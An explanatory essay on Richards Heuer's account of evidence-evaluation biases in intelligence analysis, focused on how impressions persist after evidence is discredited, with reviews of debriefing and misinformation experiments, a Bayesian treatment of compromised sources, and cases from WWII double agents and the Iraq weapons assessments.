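# Richards Heuer on impressions that outlast discredited evidence

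## What does Heuer's book say about how analysts judge evidence?

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by Richards J. Heuer Jr., an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), describes the mental errors that intelligence analysts are prone to when judging what is happening or likely to happen abroad. Analysts rely on reports that other people have gathered. These reports are usually incomplete and often contradict one another, and some come from people who want to mislead. The tenth of the book's fourteen chapters covers five biases in weighing evidence. The last is the tendency of an impression to persist after the evidence for it has been discredited.

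Heuer (1927–2018) came to psychology late. He earned a philosophy degree from Williams College in 1950, and a year later the CIA recruited him from graduate school at Berkeley. He spent 24 years in operations, which runs agents abroad. CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, an obituary in the agency's journal, traces his interest in method to a dispute among officers over whether the Soviet defector Yuriy Nosenko was genuine or a plant. Heuer found the long case against Nosenko persuasive, later found the rebuttal more persuasive, and began to wonder how two opposing arguments could both seem so well founded. In 1975 he moved to the analytic side of the agency, where he eventually headed the methodology unit. He retired in 1979 and worked as a consultant and contractor until 2016.

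Heuer's book collects articles he wrote for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986, with some editing and updating. He says in the preface that he read through the research in cognitive psychology, picked the experiments that seemed most relevant to analysts, and put them into language analysts could understand. He expected research psychologists to complain of oversimplification, and the complaint would be fair on at least two points in chapter 10. That chapter is also older than its publication date suggests, since a first version appeared in 1981 and the chapter's notes cite nothing later than 1980.

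### The argument about mindsets

A mindset is the set of expectations through which a person interprets new information. Heuer does not regard mindsets as a failing, because nobody could cope with the volume of material an analyst receives without some prior idea of what matters and how it is related. He calls a mind open only to facts an "unreachable ideal".

Mindsets form quickly and then resist change, so overturning an interpretation takes more information than forming one. Heuer illustrates this with an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter in which people watched blurred pictures of ordinary things, such as a dog on grass or a fire hydrant, come slowly into focus. The blurrier the picture was at first, and the longer people looked at the blur, the sharper it had to become before they could recognise it. Heuer's explanation is that people make an early guess and fit each new detail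 to it until the contradiction becomes too obvious to ignore.

Analysts work in much the same conditions. They start on a problem early, when the evidence is least clear, and the rest arrives in pieces too small to change their view. Their readers want an interpretation within two or three days of an event. Once an analyst has put a judgment in writing, both the analyst and the office have a stake in it.

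In the ninth chapter of the CIA (1999) edition, Heuer compares cognitive biases to optical illusions, which go on fooling people who know how they work. In another of his examples, experimenters flashed playing cards on a screen, some of them altered so that spades were red and hearts black. People who had learned of the trick got better at naming the altered cards, but they were still much slower and less accurate than with normal ones. So knowing about a bias may help somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

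If analysts need mindsets and can't see past them just by trying, the remedy has to be a procedure. Heuer wants analysts to set out their assumptions and the steps of their reasoning so that they can check them and colleagues can challenge them. His best-known procedure, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, is one way to do this.

All of this assumes that laboratory findings carry over to intelligence work. In chapter 9 of the CIA's text, Heuer defends this by saying that most of the people in these experiments were experts, such as physicians and chess masters, doing tasks close to their normal work. He also repeated some of the simpler experiments with military officers, but he gives no figures. He adds that classes of CIA analysts found the ideas relevant, which is weaker support because people can recognise themselves in an inaccurate description. Chapter 10 describes no experiments on intelligence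 analysts.

### Vivid evidence

The first bias in chapter 10, *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, is that concrete and personal information influences people more than abstract information does, even when the abstract information is better evidence. For example, a car buyer might overhear a stranger complaining that his Volvo was a lemon. The complaint may influence the buyer as much as the repair statistics in *Consumer Reports*, and more if it comes from the buyer's brother. Logically, it should have almost no effect, because it adds only one car to the sample behind the statistics.

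Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, the psychologists who were Heuer's main source for this material, called the pattern the "man-who" syndrome. For example, someone knows a man who smoked three packs a day and lived to be ninety-nine, or has just met a man who went to Turkey and can say what it is like. The equivalent for an analyst is a visit to the country under study, which is memorable but involves meeting only a narrow segment of its people. Heuer advises analysts to give anecdotes little weight unless they know them to be typical, and perhaps none where better aggregate data exist.

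Heuer writes that cigarette consumption per person did not fall for more than 20 years after the Surgeon General's report linked smoking to cancer. He adds that doctors all knew the statistics, but the further their specialty was from the lungs, the more likely they were to keep smoking. Radiologists, who look at lung X-rays every day, smoked least.

*The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) reviews 57 studies covering 1949 to 1984. Smoking among doctors fell from around 40% in the 1960s to under 10% by the 1980s, so the profession as a whole did change its behaviour as the evidence accumulated. Cigarette consumption in the country also dropped after the 1964 report. The studies that separated doctors by specialty gave inconsistent results. In Massachusetts in 1954, proctologists had the highest rate, at 82%, which fits Heuer's rule that doctors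 smoked less the closer their specialty was to the lungs. But the lowest rate, 45%, was in preventive medicine and public health, where doctors deal with population statistics more than with lungs. In California in 1982, primary care doctors smoked most. *An international review of tobacco smoking in the medical profession* lists a 1996 Israeli survey in which radiologists had the highest rate, though 260 doctors in another country and decade tell us little about the Americans Heuer had in mind. The surveys defined "smoker" in different ways, so the exact percentages are rough, but Heuer's rule still looks doubtful.

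The evidence for a general vividness effect is also mixed. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". Heuer's 1999 chapter does not mention their review. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled 43 experiments and found somewhat stronger support. Vivid versions of a message shifted attitudes by 0.31 of a standard deviation and intentions by 0.39, which are small to medium effects. Without the outliers, the figures drop to 0.17 and 0.22. Results varied widely, and in some experiments vividness made a message less persuasive. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the analysis left out studies that reported a null result without the numbers needed to include it.

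Most of those experiments compared a vivid message with a dull one, but Heuer claims that a vivid case outweighs a better statistic. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, tested something closer to this. Anecdotes persuaded more than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for instance by a severe threat or a danger to themselves, and less when engagement was low. It is unclear which result applies to an analyst, who may be writing about a severe threat to somebody else.

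The Volvo buyer has the statistics and the story at the same time. Some participants in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* also received both, in the form of a summary of how well vitamin B-12 injections treat chronic headaches and a single anecdote. Anecdotes still had an effect. The bias Heuer describes seems to be real, but it depends on the circumstances much more than his unqualified statement suggests.

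### Missing evidence

Analysts choose questions for their importance, whether or not good information exists, so they nearly always know that relevant information is missing. Ideally, they would estimate what that information might show and lower their confidence accordingly. Heuer doubts that people do this and cites an experiment with car mechanics as evidence.

The mechanics worked from a fault tree, a diagram of everything that might go wrong with a system, which here showed the reasons a car won't start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group saw the whole tree and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among the branches. Another group did the same after the experimenters had removed three branches. The breakdowns from those branches now belonged under "all other problems", but that category grew by only half as much as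 it should have.

As an invented example, suppose the first group assigns 40 breakdowns to the three branches and 10 to "all other problems". The second group should then put 50 in the last category. Instead it puts 30 there and assigns the other 20 to causes listed on the page. People who were not mechanics did considerably worse.

In *Fault trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who ran the experiment, also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. The mechanics may have erred because they trusted whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying how credible the tree's cover story was, and could attribute none of the error to credibility. The error came mainly from availability, in that people gave too little probability to causes that did not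 come to mind. Uncertainty about which category a cause belonged in added to the error. The original fault-tree experiment has held up best of the experiments behind the first four biases.

Heuer thinks intelligence problems are harder than diagnosing a faulty car, since a mechanic has a fair idea of what a complete list of possible causes would look like. He asks analysts to write down which relevant variables they lack information on, consider the different forms the missing facts might take, and adjust their confidence. They should also ask whether the lack of information is normal or is itself a sign of something. Jack Davis, a longtime CIA analyst, points out in his introduction to Heuer's book that a well-run deception leaves little evidence, so the lack of any is a poor reason to rule deception out.

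### Evidence that agrees too well

People trust a conclusion more when the evidence for it is consistent. This is often reasonable, but Heuer describes two ways that consistent evidence can mislead.

The reports may not be independent. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds on a hypothesis, and each of three reports is three times as likely to appear if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If all three repeat a single original source, which may not be apparent from reading them, they count as one report and raise the odds only to 3 to 1, or 75%.

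Consistent evidence may also mislead because there is too little of it. Heuer's example is reporting on the political attitudes of Russian military officers, where an analyst might have only a handful of accounts, all in agreement, from a large and varied group. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman mockingly called the habit of treating a small sample as though it were a large one the "law of small numbers". Even mathematical psychologists with extensive training in statistics put too much faith in the first few data points and expected experiments to repeat more reliably than they do. Heuer leaves open whether intelligence analysts share the habit. He suggests they ask how likely it is that any further reporting they could get would agree with what they have. An analyst who cannot tell should keep confidence low, however consistent the evidence.

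### Doubtful reports and the 56 percent

Much of what reaches an analyst may be wrong, because the source was biased or the story changed as it passed from subsource to source to case officer. Heuer says people handle such reports with a "best guess" strategy. They decide whether to believe a report, then either treat it as certain or drop it. An analyst who is 75% sure of a report but reasons as though it were certain will be overconfident in any conclusion drawn from it.

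A more careful analyst first estimates how likely an event would be if the evidence were reliable, then lowers the estimate because the evidence is uncertain. In Heuer's example, the analyst lowers a 75% estimate to, say, 60%. Heuer calls this an improvement but says it generally still leaves people more confident than the mathematics justifies. If a report of event X is 75% likely to be true, and event Y is 75% likely if the report is true, he multiplies the two and puts the probability of Y at 56%.

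This is a mistake. The product is the probability that the report is true *and* Y happens. Y might also happen if the report is false, and the sum leaves that possibility out. The full calculation is:

P(Y) = P(Y if the report is true) × P(true) + P(Y if the report is false) × P(false)

The first term is Heuer's 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The second is a quarter of the chance of Y when the report is false. So 56% is a minimum, correct only if Y cannot happen without X. If Y has a 15% chance when the report is false, the second term adds just under 4 points and the total is 60%, the figure Heuer gave as an example of overconfidence. If the chance is 50%, the total is 69%. If it is 75%, the total is also 75%, because the report has no bearing on Y and its unreliability doesn't lower the estimate.

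The error matters in practice because doubt about a report should pull an estimate towards what the analyst would think if the report were false, which may be well above zero. Someone who applied Heuer's calculation to a chain of doubtful reports would dismiss events that were quite likely anyway. But his criticism of the best-guess strategy still holds, since in the 15% case an analyst who treats the report as certain says 75% when the answer is 60%.

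Heuer admits that real problems involve too many interrelated items for a simple calculation like this one. He also suspects that analysts often make a cruder error than miscalculating. An analyst who receives a foreign official's supposedly private remark often cannot tell whether it was sincere, indiscreet or planted. If the remark suggests a plausible new connection between events, Heuer thinks the analyst will probably adjust their view to include it, and to the same degree as if there had been no warning about the source. He cites no experiment for this. The chapter's fifth bias concerns discredited evidence, a more extreme case in which the impression remains even after the analyst has learned that the information was worthless.

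## Do impressions outlast the evidence that created them?

Psychologists encountered belief perseverance, the survival of a discredited impression, as a practical problem in their own experiments. Many experiments depend on deceiving the subjects, for example by telling them that they are good or bad at something. Professional ethics require experimenters to undo the false impression at the end, in a conversation called debriefing. Heuer reports in *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* that experimenters found this surprisingly difficult.

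Debriefing also provides a clear standard of error. If someone forms a view from a single report and then learns that the report was invented, the view should return to where it started. It is harder to say how far two friends should change their views when they argue about capital punishment. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) give this clear standard as their reason for studying complete discrediting.

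### The experiments Heuer cites

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, one with 60 high school girls and one with 144 female undergraduates. The subjects had to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters then told each subject how well she had done, but they had assigned the results at random beforehand.

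Afterwards the experimenters told the subjects that the results were false and had been assigned at random, a procedure called outcome debriefing. According to Anderson and colleagues, the subjects understood and accepted this. Yet those told they had succeeded still rated their ability higher than those told they had failed, and expected to do better in future. Since the groups were formed at random, they should have been about equally good at the task, so the difference must have come from the false results.

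In the second experiment, observers watched the subject receive her result and overheard the debriefing, but they too kept their impressions of her ability. Wounded pride and wishful thinking are therefore poor explanations. The observers' position is also closer to that of an intelligence analyst, who is usually judging somebody else.

The finding is a little less strange given that learning a score was false does not tell a person what her real score was, so she still has to guess. But this gives the two groups no reason to guess differently.

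Heuer's other example comes from a 1976 conference paper by Lau, Lepper and Ross, in which the quality of teaching virtually guaranteed that students would succeed or fail at logical problems. Lepper and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study in more detail. High school students watched either a highly effective instructional film or a useless one, and did well or badly as a result. Some then watched the opposite film, to show them how much the teaching had differed. They recognized the difference but still judged their own abilities by their results.

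Weeks later the students answered questions about their academic preferences, unable to tell that the questions were connected to the films. Their original success or failure still affected their answers, generally more so among those who had seen both films, so the comparison hadn't helped, at least by then. The discrediting was weaker here than with the suicide notes, though, because these students really had succeeded or failed, and only the explanation had changed. Someone who has struggled through a hopeless lesson might reasonably like the subject less.

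### The debriefing that worked

Ross and his co-authors also tried process debriefing, which Heuer does not mention. In this method, the experimenter tells the subject that the result was false and then explains how an impression can survive such news. This generally removed the subjects' false views of themselves.

Heuer compares biases to optical illusions, which continue to fool people who understand them. This finding partly conflicts with that comparison, because explaining the bias to subjects seems to have largely removed it. But the subjects heard the explanation soon after forming the false impression, and it addressed that particular impression. An analyst who took a course on biases years ago has to notice unaided when the lesson applies. Some subjects, having just heard that people cling to false results, may also have adjusted their answers without changing their minds. The finding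 is weaker evidence about judgments of other people, because it concerns what subjects thought of themselves.

Later work mostly supports the idea that a fuller debriefing works better. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, report that early studies generally found standard debriefing inadequate. They cite a 2007 paper by McFarland and colleagues, who had more success when they explained how the false feedback had worked.

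Greenspan and Loftus also ran two memory experiments of their own. They showed people a 45-second video of a theft, then asked questions containing false details, such as a woman's red jacket when the jacket in the video was grey. In the first experiment, with 373 students, some still endorsed the false details about a week after an ordinary debriefing. The second, with 439 people, used a longer debriefing that explained how memory errors occur. When it also named the false details, their effect disappeared. However, naming a wrong jacket colour is easier than listing everything a false report has led someone to believe.

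People can also retain some memory of a false event after they stop believing it happened. Greenspan and Loftus describe an earlier study in which interviewers falsely suggested to people that they had ridden in a hot air balloon as children. After debriefing, more than half of those who had formed a false memory gave it up. Another 38% stopped believing in the ride but still had some memory of it, and only one person still remembered the ride and believed it had happened.

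Debriefing seems to help less with feelings. In a doctoral dissertation, Stefanie Miketta found that it failed to undo the harm from experiments that threatened people's self-image, and that the effects lasted a day or longer. In another of her experiments, people played a virtual ball-tossing game in which the other players appeared to exclude them. A revised outcome debriefing, supposedly the most effective kind, did not repair their mood. But a bad mood may linger in someone who knows its cause was fake, so it doesn't show that a false belief persisted.

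### Inventing a cause

Heuer suggests, in an explanation he calls "interesting but speculative", that people hold on to discredited information because they have already explained it to themselves. He compares this to a bell that "cannot be unrung". In the suicide-note experiment, one woman attributed her apparent success to her empathetic personality and to the writings of a novelist who had died by suicide. Another attributed her apparent failure to knowing nobody who might consider suicide. After the experimenters withdrew the results, these reasons still seemed like grounds for expecting success or failure.

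People who think they have succeeded or failed at something look for reasons that would explain that result. The reasons they find may even be true, but they don't look for reasons that would explain the opposite. Learning that the result was false doesn't supply the reasons they never looked for.

As support, Heuer cites a 1977 experiment by Ross and three colleagues. They found that explaining why something might happen in a person's life made it seem more likely. This shows that explanations can influence belief, but not that they sustain a belief after its evidence has been discredited. Anderson and colleagues tested that directly, but Heuer does not cite them.

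Their first experiment used 70 Stanford undergraduates. Sixty read a booklet about two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. In half the booklets the successful man had preferred the risky options, and in the other half he had preferred the cautious ones. The students wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and success as a firefighter. Two thirds of them then learned that the evidence was fictitious, that other students had received the opposite version, and that the experimenters did not know the true relationship.

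In the second experiment, only some of the 60 students wrote an explanation. At the end of both experiments, the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. The table shows the estimate for successful firefighters minus the estimate for unsuccessful ones, in percentage points, so a positive number means the students thought successful firefighters took more risks.

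| Students | Read that the risk-taker succeeded | Read that the cautious man succeeded | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment: explained, no debriefing | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| First experiment: explained, then debriefed | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |
| Second experiment: no explanation, no debriefing | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Second experiment: explained, then debriefed | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
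| Second experiment: no explanation, debriefed | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

If debriefing had worked completely, the gap would have fallen to about zero. In the first experiment, more than half of it remained. Anderson and colleagues write that the students' theories survived "virtually intact", because the fall after debriefing was not statistically significant. But each group had only 10 or 20 students, so a real fall could easily have failed to reach significance, and in the second experiment the fall was significant.

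Ten other students in the first experiment read nothing about which firefighter succeeded. Their average was 25.5, so people already expected successful firefighters to take more risks. The debriefed students who had read about a successful cautious man ended up far from that baseline, but only to the point of believing that risk-taking made almost no difference. In the second experiment, the corresponding groups' averages stayed clearly negative.

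Writing an explanation made the false belief more durable. In the second experiment, 67% of the original gap survived among debriefed students who had written one, compared with 48% among those who had not. For predictions about new trainees, 73% survived with an explanation and 15% without, and the 15% was too small to distinguish from zero. For predictions about new test questions, the figures were 84% and 45%. So debriefing removed more than half of the effect when students had not been asked for an explanation. This is a milder result than Heuer's bell suggests, but intelligence analysts write explanations as part of their job.

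The students did not appear to doubt the debriefing. When Anderson and colleagues interviewed them afterwards, all of them could describe it accurately and none voiced any suspicion of it. They thought that the relationship they had read about happened to be the true one. One student warned the experimenters that the study would fail because nobody could ever believe the opposite.

Anderson and colleagues concede that a student might reasonably keep some of the new belief after learning that the cases were invented. Fictitious cases can draw attention to a real mechanism, such as the danger of acting rashly in a fire, or remind someone of genuine evidence. But the experimenters could produce either belief equally easily, and the two cannot both be right. A student's belief may therefore be defensible even though the process that produced it is unreliable.

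Other experiments give mixed evidence on how much of the effect comes from people explaining their results to themselves. In 1979 Fleming and Arrowood found no perseverance in subjects they had distracted from doing this, as Heuer's account predicts. In 1985 Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff told some subjects in advance that their feedback would be false, and it still influenced their judgments. People have little reason to explain a score they already know is meaningless, so something besides explanation probably contributed.

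An economic experiment that Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis published in 2025 found a similar effect. Participants estimated probabilities from random draws and sometimes learned that an earlier draw carried no information. They adjusted less to this news than to an equally informative new draw, although the task gave them hardly any causal story to hold on to. The researchers argue that retractions are harder to process, and participants did take longer over them and make more mistakes. Explaining a piece of information seems to make it harder to give up, but people can have trouble giving it up even without an explanation.

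### When someone else withdraws the claim

Anderson and colleagues had written their evidence themselves, so they could say with complete authority that it was false. Heuer points out that evidence is rarely discredited so thoroughly outside the laboratory. For example, it may be unclear whether an agent is under hostile control. Experiments on retracted news come closer to these conditions. People who read a claim and then a retraction often go on using the claim, which researchers call the continued influence effect.

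Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, used a common version of the task with 435 people. In the story, a waterworks stops taking water from a river full of dead fish. One reporter says that a pharmaceutical company dumped toxic waste there. A second reporter then says there is no evidence of this and that the company's factory complied with all standards. About 45 minutes after the story, participants rated statements, including one that the company should take responsibility.

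One explanation is that people build a mental picture of the event and do not fully revise it. If the company is innocent, nothing in the story explains the dead fish. This explanation resembles Heuer's causal account. Hey and colleagues cite experiments in which a retraction worked better when it supplied another cause, though the retracted claim often kept some influence. The rival explanation is that people remember the claim but fail to recall the retraction when they need it.

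To compare these, the researchers varied the credibility of both reporters. They described each as either a journalist, with an example of his accurate reporting, or a blogger, with an example of his misleading reporting. Some participants received this description just before each statement, and others only after they had read the statement and answered questions about the event.

Among participants who knew the reporters' credibility in advance, the accusation persisted more when the accuser was credible and less when the retractor was, by about the same amount. Among those who found out afterwards, neither reporter's credibility made a detectable difference. At first, these participants had relied on the accusation about as much as people who knew it came from a reliable journalist. They seem to have trusted an unknown source by default and then failed to correct for what they learned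 about him.

The late result fits Heuer's warning better than the early one does. If a reliable journalist accuses the company and an unreliable blogger defends it, readers *should* go on suspecting the company, because the retraction may be wrong. Ignoring a source's poor record because it came to light late is harder to defend. Still, the participants had learned only that the reporter had been wrong before, which is much weaker evidence against the story than learning that he had invented it. Hey and colleagues also accept that some participants may not have remembered the descriptions by the time of the test, although they think this unlikely.

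Even a credible retractor does not always help. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, trustworthy retractors did no better than expert ones. The paper also cites an experiment by Ecker and Antonio in which trustworthy retractors failed to reduce continued influence, possibly because participants had become sceptical of retractions in general. Alternatively, people may overlook a source's reliability unless something draws their attention to it. Hey and colleagues showed each reporter's description on its own screen, which may be why the description had an effect when it came early enough.

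Retractions sometimes work. In 2020 Ecker and Rodricks found that once false allegations were retracted, they no longer influenced people's stated impressions of the accused. The observers in the suicide-note experiment had kept their impressions of another person's ability, but they had watched her receive the false result, whereas Ecker and Rodricks's participants had only read about the accused.

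## What happens when an intelligence source is discredited?

At the end of *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, Heuer imagines an analyst who learns that a long-standing clandestine source is under hostile control, meaning that an opposing service decides what the source reports. The analyst has already formed impressions from those reports and can easily justify keeping those impressions by reasoning that the reports may have been true anyway or that the news about the source may be wrong.

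It is sometimes reasonable to think the reports were true. A service that runs a double agent has to pass on a good deal of accurate information, or the other side will stop trusting him. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford don who helped run Britain's double agents in the Second World War, wrote in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972) that a lie "will only be believed if it rests on a firm foundation of previous truth". Much of an exposed agent's file may therefore be correct, though the analyst can't tell which parts.

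Doubting a report that discredits an agent can be reasonable, since accusations against agents are sometimes mistaken. But the doubt is circular when it rests on what the agent reported. Suppose an agent warns of an attack and the analyst believes him. The analyst then hears that the agent is under enemy control, but reasons that an agent who revealed a real attack must be loyal. He is using the attack to show that the agent can be trusted, when his only evidence for the attack is the agent's word. Satellite photographs of troops massing would break the circle because they don't depend on the agent.

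News that a source has been compromised can be unclear, as a case from 1941 shows. A British double agent codenamed Snow came back from Lisbon saying that his German contact had accused him of double-crossing them and that he had confessed everything. Yet the Germans had given him £10,000. They had also taken his companion, another British agent, to Germany, interrogated him thoroughly and let him go. According to Masterman, the British thought it most likely that Snow had made up the confession because his position had become too complicated for him. They closed the case anyway, radioing the Germans that Snow was too ill to continue.

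### Why a leak may not ruin a deception

Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) considers this problem from the deceiver's side. If impressions persist after the evidence for them is discredited, a story planted through a double agent may continue to mislead the other side even after it discovers that the agent is controlled. Leaks should therefore hurt a deceiver less than planners have assumed. Heuer makes one serious exception, for deceptions that protect a military plan. Having such a deception exposed may be worse than never having tried it, because the exposure can draw attention to the real plan.

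Heuer also argues that deceptions seldom fail when they reinforce what the target already believes, because people explain away evidence that doesn't fit. This is a different reason to expect a deception to survive a leak, since a target who explains away the warning signs never concludes that the source is false. In the experiments on discredited evidence, people kept the impression even after accepting that the information was false. Most of Heuer's historical examples involve targets explaining away warnings.

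Heuer's most extreme example comes from Masterman's book. The British wanted the Germans to realise that one agent was under British control. If the Germans saw how badly he was run, they might conclude that the better-run agents were genuine. The agent appears to have been Scruffy, a Belgian seaman who arrived in September 1941 with secret ink and a cover address in Lisbon. Someone working for the British impersonated him and made what Masterman calls "crass and blatant" mistakes. The Germans went on treating him as reliable, and the British eventually dropped the case.

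The Germans never accepted that Scruffy was controlled, so the case doesn't show that an impression can outlast discredited evidence. Money and prestige may also explain why they didn't accept it. Any officer of the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, could recruit and run agents, and his standing and probably his income depended on how good they seemed. When Berlin doubted an agent, the officer running him was his chief defender. According to information the British obtained after the war, some Abwehr officials had deliberately ignored suspicions because they preferred a disloyal agent to none.

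Masterman noticed a milder version of the same attachment among British case officers, who could become obsessed with the importance of their own agents. He also thought some of the German trust was sensible. When British agents repeatedly reported preparations to invade Norway and no invasion came, the Germans could suppose that the Allies had changed their plans, or that dummy landing craft had fooled an honest agent. Either was easier to believe than that a man with years of good reporting had been lying throughout.

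Heuer also cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was tried, although the victim had some warning every time. This rate may overstate how often deception succeeds in general, because deceptions that achieved nothing are less likely to enter the historical record. It also provides little evidence about what happens once a victim recognises the deception.

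### Genuine information taken for a trick

In ten of Whaley's cases, detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. Five sets of plans were fabrications, and the enemy believed all five. The other five were genuine, and the enemy rejected four of them as fakes. The recipients were right in only one case out of ten, and would probably have done better by guessing at random.

Ten cases is a very small sample, and the way Whaley chose them may have made the result look worse. He was studying surprise and deception, so he was less likely to include a victim who believed a genuine plan and prepared for the attack. But the pattern is plausible, because a deceiver writes false plans to match what the enemy expects, while an attacker who wants surprise chooses a real plan that the enemy doesn't expect. Anyone who judges captured plans by how well they fit expectations will tend to get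 both kinds wrong.

Heuer doubts that telling analysts to be more suspicious would help much. A suspicious analyst will probably throw out the evidence that least fits their expectations. If the deception plays on those expectations, this will be the genuine evidence. Suspicious analysts can also see deception where there is none. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that Egyptian President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an attack. Sadat made the visit that month and addressed the Israeli parliament.

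Heuer thinks deception is an attractive explanation because it turns accidents and contradictions into parts of a plan. Intelligence officers also tend to admire colleagues who detect it. Once people suspect deception, they can make almost any evidence fit, and Heuer writes that this was the CIA's difficulty with Yuriy Nosenko, the defector whose case first interested Heuer in method. Nothing Nosenko reported could clear him, because wrong information meant he was lying and correct information could be explained as something the Soviets had let him reveal to build trust.

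The case is an example of unfounded suspicion only if Nosenko was genuine, which Heuer eventually found the more persuasive view. The dispute was bitter enough to affect careers. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, Heuer feared in 1975 that his position on Nosenko would prevent further promotion in operations. An internal review released by the CIA (2019) found that people disagreed about how the case had affected other operations against the Soviet Union, but the reviewers had no time to study the question in depth.

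### How far belief should fall

Since analysts can err by believing too much or too little, they need some idea of how far a belief should move when a source comes under suspicion. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(claim true after the report) = P(true) × P(report if true) ÷ [P(true) × P(report if true) + P(false) × P(report if false)]

In an invented example, an analyst gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and a source then reports that it is true. A sound source would send this report with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The probability that the claim is true and the source reports it is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. The probability that the claim is false and the source still reports it is 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. The analyst should now give the claim a 72% chance of being true, which is 0.18 divided by the total of 0.25.

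Then the analyst learns that the source is 80% likely to be under hostile control. How far to retreat depends on what a controlled source would have sent. Suppose the opposing service would send the report with probability 0.35 whether or not the claim is true. Allowing for the 20% chance that the source is sound, the probability of receiving the report is:

- if the claim is true, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.40
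- if the claim is false, 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.30

These figures give a probability of about 36%. It stays a little above the original 30% because the source may still be sound. The table repeats the calculation for two other ways an opposing service might behave.

| If the source is controlled, the other side | Chance a controlled source sends the report if the claim is true | Chance if false | Belief in the claim |
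|---|---:|---:|---:|
| sends the report regardless of the truth | 0.35 | 0.35 | 36% |
| is trying to mislead | 0.10 | 0.50 | 17% |
| is sending mostly true reports to build trust | 0.50 | 0.10 | 69% |

If the other side is trying to mislead, an analyst should believe a discredited report's claim less than before the report arrived. A lie is informative when it shows what an enemy wants people to think. Unlike the random scores in the debriefing experiments, an exposed agent's reports usually serve a purpose, so an analyst who simply discards them may lose information.

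The same numbers show how circular reasoning distorts the analyst's estimates. Suppose the other side is trying to mislead, but the analyst starts from the 72% that the report produced instead of the original 30%. This counts the report twice, so the analyst gives the claim a 55% probability when it should be 17%. The analyst also lowers the chance that the source is controlled from 80% to 65%, when it should have risen to 86% because a controlled source was more likely than a sound one to send this report.

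Choosing the probabilities is harder than doing the arithmetic, because analysts have to guess what the other side wants and whether it knows that the agent has been exposed. If it does know, it might send the truth through him in the hope that nobody will believe it. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) describes a prototype that helps analysts detect deception with a Bayesian network, which can link many such probabilities but still depends on sensible estimates of them.

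### The report that nobody recalled

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, relying largely on reports that it could make them in mobile facilities. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of such a programme. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential commission, examines how the sources failed. One was a man associated with the Iraqi National Congress, a group opposed to Saddam Hussein. His only report said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade inspectors.

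The Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which collects information from human sources, first interviewed him in February 2002. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator. In May, Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so, and senior policymakers learned that he was unreliable. But by July, analysts were using his report again. The report contributed to the October estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

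The commission found a simpler cause for this than Heuer's bias. Defense HUMINT had never recalled the report or attached the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that it applied, although reports did not always make their source clear. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice even attended the meetings to check Powell's speech, but he did not realise that the information under discussion came from this source.

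The remedy for this is mostly clerical, and Defense HUMINT later began reissuing such reports with the warning attached. That would not have changed the main judgment about Iraq, though, since the commission found that sources linked to the Iraqi National Congress had a negligible effect on the overall assessments. The judgment about mobile facilities depended mainly on a different source.

### The doubts about Curveball

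Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer. The CIA could find no connection between him and the Iraqi National Congress. A foreign service interviewed him and shared the results but would not let the Americans question him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 of his reports on mobile weapons facilities.

*Case Study* describes several warnings about Curveball. In May 2000, an American who met him was troubled that he appeared to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, which the foreign service had said he didn't speak. In April 2002, a second foreign service said it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but found some of his behaviour typical of fabricators. Satellite images also showed a wall across the route he said the mobile trailers used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the Iraqis might have put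 up a temporary wall to deceive them.

This explanation of the wall made Curveball's story as hard to disprove as the case against Nosenko. The procedure for checking him was also nearly circular. Defense HUMINT officials considered a source validated if analysts found his information credible. The analysts found Curveball credible partly because his story was detailed and fitted what they already believed about Iraq, and they then used the story to support those beliefs.

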